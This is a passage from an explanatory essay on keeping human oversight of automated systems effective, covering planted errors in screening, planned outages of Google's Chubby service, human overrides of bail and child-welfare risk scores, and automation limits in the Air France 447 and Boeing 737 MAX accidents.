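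Searching for rare targets seems to work in a similar way. In experiments that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently, but seeing water bottles frequently did not help them find a rare gun. A hospital that wants radiologists to catch both the misses and the false alarms of an X-ray program would therefore have to plant both kinds of error. If it only plants scans on which the program overlooks a collapsed lung, radiologists may still accept a report of fluid that isn't there.

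Bahner and colleagues tested the students on the same day as the training, so their experiment can't show how long the effect lasts. In visual search, the effect of bursts fades quickly, which suggests that one training day a year might not be enough, though noticing a weapon in a picture is a different task from deciding whether to trust an aid.

### Switching off a service that is too reliable

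Computer engineers have a related problem with services that almost never fail. Chubby, a lock service at Google, helps programs on many computers coordinate, for example to agree on which of them is in charge. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams began to write programs that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those programs failed too, and users often noticed.

Google's engineers make sure that Chubby meets its availability target without exceeding it by much. If real failures have not used up the permitted downtime in a quarter, they take the service down on purpose. Suppose the target is 99.95%, which permits about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If real failures have taken up five minutes, the engineers can switch Chubby off for up to about an hour. A team that has come to depend on it too heavily then finds out early, while the mistake is still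 fairly easy to correct.

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, gives the general advice "Don't overachieve", because users rely on the performance they get, whatever the published target is. It also suggests slowing some requests down, or designing a service so that it is no faster when few people are using it.

Fault injection resembles a planned outage but has a different purpose. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random so that engineers can find out whether the rest of the service keeps working, ideally without customers noticing. A planned Chubby outage is meant to correct the expectations of the teams that depend on Chubby, so they need to notice it. The published target, rather than a list of faults to try, determines how long the outage lasts. Google mentions that fault injection can also help set expectations.

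Google gives no figures for how many failures its planned outages have prevented. The method also suits software better than people. A program that can't work without Chubby stops when Chubby does, so its owners know at once. A doctor who has stopped looking for bowel growths because software usually marks them can carry on without the software, and nobody will discover the problem unless they measure detection rates. An outage is also obvious, unlike a wrong answer. Going by Bahner's experiment, regular outages would teach doctors to manage without the software but not to notice when it is wrong.

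### Taking turns at the controls

People can also take over one task for a while, as Bainbridge recommended. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment on constant reliability. Some participants took over engine monitoring from the automated routine for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions.

Before some participants took over the task, all groups were poor at noticing the routine's failures. Afterwards, those who had taken over noticed significantly more of them during roughly 40 more minutes with the automation. The method also worked when the researchers gave the task back only to participants who had been monitoring badly. That version doesn't interrupt people who are already paying attention, but it needs some way of measuring attention during normal work, which planted failures could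 provide.

Airline pilots practise manual flying for a somewhat different reason, to keep the skill itself. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

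This suggests that pilots who steer by hand while the computer navigates are practising the skill they are least likely to lose. Practice should probably include working without the map. However, the researchers did not assign some pilots to practise and others not to, so the study can't show how much practice would help. Hand-flying also takes attention that the crew may need in busy airspace. Practising in a simulator avoids that risk but takes pilots away from their normal work.

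### Deciding before seeing the advice

Instead of running occasional exercises, a designer can add a step to every decision that makes people think before they accept a system's advice. This is called a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds in an experiment with 199 people. Participants either made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for the suggestion to appear, or had to ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others, so the people who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

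A compulsory pause of 30 seconds adds 50 minutes to every 100 scans, and a radiologist who must read each scan before seeing the program's answer saves no time. The "safety net" in the German breast-screening study took less time because it interrupted radiologists only when they disagreed with the program. However, it could not catch cancers that both the radiologist and the program had missed.

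*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes another attempt to limit friction, in which the system explains why its answer might be wrong, but only when the user's trust is high. Earlier studies found that such counter-explanations reduce over-reliance compared with explanations that support the answer. The researchers expected selective use to work better than showing them every time. Such a system has to estimate the user's trust, and if the estimate is poor, the warnings will come at the wrong moments.

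### Recent experiments with AI tools

Few trials from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether planted errors or withheld advice make people check an AI tool more carefully. Researchers more often plant errors to measure over-reliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, people used AI help on five writing projects, three of which contained artificial errors. They generally judged those three less accurately than the other two. Only some of the differences in over-reliance between the forcing functions tested were statistically significant.

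*Think Before You Accept* (2026) was designed to test whether students accept fewer AI suggestions uncritically when they must justify each choice in writing. Students received eight suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Because of a technical error, students in the group that did not have to justify its choices could not select more than one suggestion if they wanted to accept only some. The researchers therefore did not analyse which suggestions that group chose, so there is no clean comparison of how well the two groups spotted the flawed ones.

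In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes declined to. The researchers randomised when it declined and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes declined to give any, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less.

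Accepting more advice was an improvement in this experiment because all the advice was sound, but it would be harmful if the advice were wrong. The experiment shows that withholding advice doesn't always put experienced users off a system, but not that it makes them check the system's answers more carefully.

### Keeping planted errors away from real cases

The most serious objection to planted errors is that somebody may act on one. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on her screen. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the software was supposed to display "This is a test" after a short delay, but it did not. Staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing, and the authorities closed the security checkpoints for about two hours. The disruption affected at least 120 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times'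 *A ‘Suspicious Image’ Disrupts Atlanta Airport*.

This was expensive but fail-safe. Without a message to the contrary, staff treated the image as real, as they should. It would be much worse if the software labelled a real bomb as a test. The second look at the bag without the fake guards against this, but only if the screener looks properly. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system has indicated that it shows no fake. Airports therefore also need covert tests with real objects, so that screeners continue to expect threats that don't come from the software.

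Some systems for checked baggage insert a complete stored image of a bag with a weapon between the images of real bags, so the test doesn't alter or hide the image of any passenger's bag. Staff can review the stored images beforehand, remove unrealistic ones, and add harmless bags to measure false alarms. A hospital could do the same with complete scans under invented patient names. It should also block reports under those names from leaving the test system, so that a scan someone forgot to label as a test can't lead to treatment.

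### Effort and distrust

Planted errors also take up time. Suppose the X-ray program makes ten errors in 10,000 scans, and the hospital adds 300 planted scans that take two minutes each, or ten hours in total. If radiologists then catch six of the ten real errors instead of five, the hospital has spent ten hours to catch one more. Slower reading of the real scans may take even more time. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, where volunteers searched for letters, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when there were planted targets, compared with 13.5 seconds otherwise. If radiologists slowed down by as much, the 10,000 real scans would take another 26 hours. Some of that time is the extra care the hospital wanted, but the hospital would still have to hire more radiologists or take the time from their other work.

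Bainbridge objected that deliberate failures create distrust, an effect that is harder to quantify. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that was set to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Failures on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones, so users may not work out for themselves which errors should worry them.

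With the X-ray program, a radiologist who cannot tell planted errors from real ones would see 310 errors in 10,300 scans and conclude that the program is wrong 3% of the time, when its real rate is 0.1%. The hospital can prevent this by announcing the scheme in advance, revealing each planted error as soon as the radiologist has responded, and publishing the program's real error rate separately. Planted tests seem to remain useful even when people know about them. Airport screeners know about TIP, and Chen and Howe's volunteers knew about the planted targets and still found more of the real ones.

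A hospital could test whether planted errors help radiologists catch real ones by using them in randomly chosen reading rooms and comparing the share of real errors caught in rooms with and without them. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the trial would need nearly 400 real errors in each group. At one error per 1,000 scans, that means almost 800,000 scans in total. The size of such a trial may be one reason the evidence on planted tests consists mostly of laboratory experiments and scores on the planted errors themselves.

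## Do human overrides make decisions better?

Planted errors, planned outages and enforced practice are meant to help people catch more of a system's mistakes. But people who question a system more often will also overturn some correct decisions. Overriding improves decisions only if the mistakes people correct outnumber the ones they add.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong in a share e of cases. People correct a share h of its errors, but wrongly overturn a share f of its right answers. The error rate after overriding is then

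e × (1 − h) + f × (1 − e)

which is lower than e only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the X-ray program reads 1,000 scans and gets ten wrong, so e is 1%. A radiologist who corrects half of the errors removes five. If she also overturns 0.5% of the 990 correct readings, she adds about five errors, and the total stays at about ten. If she overturns just 2% of them, she adds about 20, and the total rises to about 25.

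The margin shrinks as the system improves. The table assumes that people correct half of the errors.

| System's error rate (e) | Overriding helps only if people overturn fewer than this share of right answers | How many times likelier people must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 9 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 19 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 999 |

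The last column is (1 − e) / e, which doesn't depend on the share of errors people correct. In practice that share probably falls as a system improves, because people check less. If it does, f has to fall even faster than it does in the middle column.

In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right exactly when the system was wrong, so overrides make decisions more accurate overall only if more than half of them are right. A hospital can find this out by checking only the scans on which somebody overruled the program, without looking for every error the program made.

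The reasoning so far assumes that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If missing a disease does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, overruling a "normal" reading is worthwhile when more than one in 11 such overrides is right. In the German breast-screening study, only about one in 95 such overrides found a cancer, so they were worth making only if a missed cancer is at least 94 times as harmful as a needless recall. Counting the reading time would raise that threshold.

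### Bail judges and a risk score

Bail judges in the US decide whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a recommendation from a program that estimates the risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The program added up points for things like a defendant's age and earlier convictions. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

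By law, these judges were supposed to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. It is hard to tell how many of their overrides were right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may also override the program just because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, without being any worse at judging risk.

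To deal with the second problem, the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone.

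The judges increased misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the program. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the program and 69% did worse than if they had picked at random whom to release. The standard errors are about 6 and 14 points, so the 69% figure is much less certain. Angelova and colleagues also report the 90% figure in the abstract of their version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

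The judges may have had aims that the study didn't measure. But the result was almost the same when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Most judges also did worse than the program within every group of defendants the researchers examined. A new arrest is an imperfect measure of a new crime, although that affects both the judges' results and the program's.

The other 10% of judges beat the program. The data were too noisy to identify them individually and reliably, so the researchers compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the program with all the rest. The two groups overrode the program about equally often and treated the facts the program also used in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the program did not have.

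The weaker group was less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither is a strong predictor of risk. It was more lenient than the better group towards defendants with an aggravating factor on file, such as a threat to the community, even though such factors do predict misconduct. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. Years of experience made no significant difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

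Weaker judges also reacted to news unrelated to the case in front of them. After police arrested another defendant who was on pretrial release for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable change in misconduct. The better judges' release rates hardly changed.

Luck alone doesn't seem to explain why some judges did better. Judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, after a correction for noise. Still, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls 62 judges a small sample and treats the evidence on what the better ones do as suggestive. It also notes that several other studies find that judges often override such programs.

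Judges in this setting had little chance to do well. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. A judge who hears evidence from both sides might have more to add.

The recommendations themselves may also be flawed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score, and suggests that the recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who often overrides them towards leniency could improve decisions even without being able to tell which defendants are dangerous.

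### Child-welfare staff and a broken score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. If the program predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in care, an investigation is "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

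The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores, mainly by making the database return zeros for facts that were on file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Such evidence is rare because it would be unethical to run an experiment that gives wrong scores to people who make decisions about child abuse.

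Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the program arrived, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterwards, so they had not simply ignored it. Among calls that qualified as mandatory under the recalculated score, staff investigated 58% before the program and 71% with it.

But staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of the calls the program had marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When a call should have been mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

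The figures for mandatory calls look poor by the arithmetic above. Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, so their overrides would improve decisions only if more than about 40% of the flags were mistaken. But this calculation assumes that the recalculated score is always right, which it isn't, because it measures one part of the risk and staff are supposed to consider what the caller says as well.

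The investigators' later findings are a better test. Among the investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. So staff were often right to take a case more seriously than its score indicated. There is no similar evidence on the calls staff dropped, because nobody investigated them.

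The study has other weaknesses. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Some scores differed because a family's records had changed since the call, for example when staff named a different adult as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault.

The researchers suggest several reasons why the staff did well. Staff could hear the call and had time to look up the same records the program used, so they could see the real number of earlier cases when the program wrongly counted zero. They had also learned the job before the program existed and knew how to read the raw records. The researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

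The program showed a score but no reasons for it. A list of reasons would have shown staff the zeros, which might have exposed the fault. But staff might also have decided that the list was enough and that they didn't need to open the records.

People sometimes catch errors in one direction more often than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where clerical mistakes had made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

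### People and machines across many experiments

The bail and child-welfare studies come from two workplaces and found very different results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, shows what happens on average, at least in experiments. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

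Combinations of people and automated systems did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

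| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the review task, they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will struggle to know which of the AI's answers to reject.

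This weakens the case for human override as a general safeguard, because organisations usually bring in a machine for tasks it does better than their staff. But the comparison is demanding because the better of the two is chosen after the results are known. A hospital may not know beforehand whether its program or its radiologists will do better on next year's patients. The experiments also measured average performance on ordinary tasks, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters that a person might prevent.

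*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating version by the same team, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). That shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

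In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in the new one, AI help improved people's performance more when the AI explained its answers. Combinations of people and AI also did better, on both comparisons, when they handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a fixed division of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. If the result holds up, giving people their own part of the job may be better than giving them a veto over all of it.

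That is only a hypothesis, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, many of the AI models in it are probably out of date.

### Do overseers remove discrimination?

Laws often require human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a 2023 experiment in which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether it does. They recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time.

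The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or returned more money. Some decided alone, and others saw recommendations from one of two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

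Participants followed the two kinds of AI equally often. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants could have overridden any of these recommendations and knew about the problem, but they did not cancel out the AI's bias.

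Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their choices partly reflected their own preferences about gender and nationality, about as strongly with AI as without it. Overriding therefore let participants' own bias back into decisions, so the AI's bias and the overseer's can both affect the same decision.

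The 13 participants interviewed said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, although choosing people to do sums is very different from interviewing candidates for a real job.

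Evidence from courts is mixed. A risk score in Kentucky was meant to make bail fairer, but Albright (2023) found that its recommendations for leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, her earlier work gave two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode them more often for Black defendants with low or moderate scores than for white ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) adds that the number of releases did not rise in the end.

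In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the program among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and the judges who predicted misconduct best also tended to be fairer. In Allegheny County, staff were about as willing to follow the program for Black children as for white ones. An organisation has to compare its overseers' overrides across groups to find out whether they remove discrimination or add to it.

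### Letting people adjust the answer a little

People sometimes refuse to use a program after seeing it make mistakes, even if they know it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It seems to be the opposite of over-reliance, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found the two in different kinds of task. Studies of over-reliance tend to involve diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as a fault in an engine, while studies of aversion tend to involve forecasts, such as how well a student will do. Even the best forecasting programs are often wrong, so people who use them keep seeing them make mistakes.

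Giving people some control over a program's answer makes them more willing to use it. In earlier experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people knowingly gave up some accuracy for this control. Allowing small adjustments can still reduce the average error, because more people use the program. Suppose a program's predictions of exam marks are off by 10 points on average, and teachers' predictions are off by 15. If half the teachers refuse to use the program, the average error is 12.5 points. If all of them use it on condition that they can move each prediction by up to two points, the average error is at most 12, even if every adjustment makes the prediction worse.

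Letting people slightly adjust a program's answers helps them accept it but offers little protection against serious errors. Hotline staff in Allegheny County sometimes saw scores that were more than 12 points too low, and being allowed to change them by two points would not have helped. A decision to release or detain someone can't be slightly adjusted. A designer who wants people to accept a program and catch its worst errors needs to allow small adjustments for everyday use and provide a separate way to reject an answer completely.

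Recommendations can also influence people's decisions by changing who gets blamed for mistakes. In a later draft of her research, Albright finds that recommendations for leniency made judges 30% to 40% more likely to choose lenient bail in marginal cases. She thinks one reason may be that judges get less blame for a mistake when the program recommended the same decision.

### What good overrides have in common

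The clearest advantage a person can have is information the machine lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives the usual argument for letting judges override a program, that the data may contain errors or the case may be unusual. The hotline staff had the call and the correct records, and the better bail judges used facts that were not in the risk score. Angelova and colleagues also mention a study in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received information about the patient's background.

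People who have information the machine lacks can improve decisions even if the machine is more accurate overall. But extra information doesn't always help. The weaker judges, for example, treated a missing telephone number as a sign of danger.

People need feedback to learn which information matters. Bail judges can find out that someone they released has committed a crime, but never that someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble, which probably teaches them to be too cautious. Public attention does not make up for this missing feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they faced re-election, but misconduct hardly changed. An organisation can provide better feedback by following up a random sample of overrides, including those where nobody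 complained.

Time matters because people have to look up whatever the machine missed. The hotline staff had time for this and the bail judges had little, but the two jobs differ in too many other ways for the comparison alone to show that time made the difference. Studies of automation bias have found that time pressure can increase over-reliance on the machine.

Finally, people should override selectively, because the results depend on which cases they choose. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring in which managers who often overrode a program's advice hired worse employees. In their own study, however, the better judges overrode as often as the others, so a low override rate doesn't guarantee good overrides.

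A hospital could allow radiologists to override the X-ray program only when they can name information the program didn't have, such as an earlier scan or a recent operation. In the example at the start of this section, a radiologist who corrected five errors and added 20 left patients with 25 wrong readings. If the rule stopped most of her overrides, so that she corrected three errors and added one, patients would get eight wrong readings, fewer than the 25 with unrestricted overrides or the 10 from the program alone. But the rule would also prevent her from correcting two of the program's errors, and some radiologists may learn to write down any reason that gets an override through.

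The hospital could also let only some radiologists override freely, based on their records, but a useful record takes a long time to build. If 60 of a radiologist's first 100 overrides were right, her true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so she may be no better than the minimum. At four overrides per 1,000 scans, she would need to read 25,000 scans to make 100 overrides, and by then the hospital may have installed a new version of the program with different weaknesses.

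## Who should have the last word when there are only seconds to act?

Hotline staff in Allegheny County had time to look up a family's records before they overruled a risk score. A pilot close to the ground or a missile crew with a fast target on its radar may have only seconds. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the person's command or the machine's takes priority when the two conflict.

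### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit is one that the person at the controls cannot exceed. A soft limit warns or resists, but the person can deliberately push past it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Airbus and Boeing, the two main makers of large airliners, which are known for opposite approaches. Airbus flight computers block commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. In a Boeing, the pilot has final authority and can carry out a manoeuvre that the system warns against.

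In a modern Airbus, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further. In a Boeing 777, the control wheel starts to push back at about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. Overriding a limit by physical force suits emergencies because it takes effort but hardly any time, unlike responding to an on-screen confirmation box.

The usual argument for soft limits is that breaking a limit is sometimes the lesser evil. Suppose an airliner is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. If the pilot can pull up at no more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, the Airbus limit, the aircraft loses about 350 metres before levelling out. At four times gravity, it loses about 180 metres, though the pull may bend the wings. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled out of a dive at about five times gravity. The aircraft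 was badly damaged, but everyone on board survived.

Defenders of hard limits reply that their aircraft would probably not have got into that dive, and that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once without worrying about a stall or a broken wing. Kahn and her co-authors favor neither approach and think either can work if designers apply it consistently and explain it to pilots. Their evidence consists of case studies, so it couldn't show a small difference in safety between the two.

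### When a hard limit switches itself off

Airbus's hard limits depend on sensors. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, explains how the Airbus A330 checks its airspeed measurements. The flight computers receive three measurements and normally use the middle one. If one strays too far from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree too much, the computers reject both and switch to a different control law, the set of rules that turns stick movements into movements of the wings and tail. They also switch if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

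| Control law | What the stick controls | What prevents a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | How hard the aircraft pulls up or down, and how fast it rolls | A hard limit, even with the stick fully back |
| Alternate 2 | How hard the aircraft pulls up or down, and the roll surfaces directly | A warning only |
| Direct | All the control surfaces directly | A warning only |

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. The hard limit that prevents this switches off when the speed measurements fail, which is also when pilots find it hardest to judge their speed. But keeping the limit on would be risky too, because a hard limit that acts on bad data can create an emergency that the pilot has little power to stop. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data caused the flight computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down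 twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and BEA's account of what followed covers less than five minutes:

- At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The less experienced co-pilot took the controls. The aircraft began to roll, and he corrected the roll but also pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly.
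- At 2:10:16, the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. He noticed the change of control law and read out messages from the warning screen. He also asked his colleague several times to descend.
- At 2:10:51, the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The co-pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.
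- At about 2:11:42, the captain came back. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute.
- At 2:14:28, it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The original fault had lasted 61 seconds at most, and one speed display was right again after 29 seconds. An aircraft in steady cruise will stay close to its altitude for that long if the pilots make only small corrections. But the crew had to work this out while surprised, in turbulence and at night. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

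The cockpit displays made the diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but did not display a message about it. The pilots saw only a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. Green guidance bars disappeared from the main display and came back several times, and may have suggested that the co-pilot should keep the nose up.

The stall warning was misleading as well. Its designers had made it switch off below a measured speed of 60 knots, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to work. The measured speed fell below that during the stall, so whenever the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speed rose and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

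The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also failed to react to stall warnings as expected and had tended to think they were false, so this crew's first reaction was not unusual. The investigators also criticized a broader assumption behind the design, that the crew can steady the aircraft and identify the fault. Every emergency procedure depends on this, so if surprise prevents both, all the procedures fail together, as redundant channels do in a common-cause failure.

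In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the crash. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), the accusations included Air France's failure to train pilots for iced-up sensors. Both companies said they would appeal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on the Air France flight gave up control when its data became unreliable, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX it kept intervening on the basis of a false reading. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

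The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. The captain could stop it with a thumb switch that moved the tail back, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea.

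The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted an unwanted nose-down movement of the tail, but Boeing designed MCAS to bypass this safeguard. The remaining override was a pair of switches that cut electric power to the tail, after which pilots had to move it with a hand wheel. Boeing expected crews to use these switches because they were part of an existing checklist for a runaway tail. But that checklist described a continuous movement, and MCAS kept stopping and starting. The faulty sensor also made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about speed and altitude.

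The override could work. The day before, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the cut-off switches and landed safely. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit, who was free to think while the others flew.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines about the switches. The crew used them after MCAS pushed the nose down, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressing on the tail made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric power back on for help, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The two crashes killed 346 people.

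In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to the unwanted movement within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Kahn and colleagues quote a review in which US accident investigators found that the pilots' responses on the two fatal flights, and on the flight the day before the first crash, did not match Boeing's assumptions. They think Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for what pilots already know.

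The US regulator allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the tail further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. Pilots also get revised checklists, simulator training and an alert when the sensors disagree. Two sensors are enough here because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The limit on how far MCAS can move the tail may matter most, since a pilot who has never heard of MCAS will still pull back when the nose drops.

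### A fighter that pulls itself up
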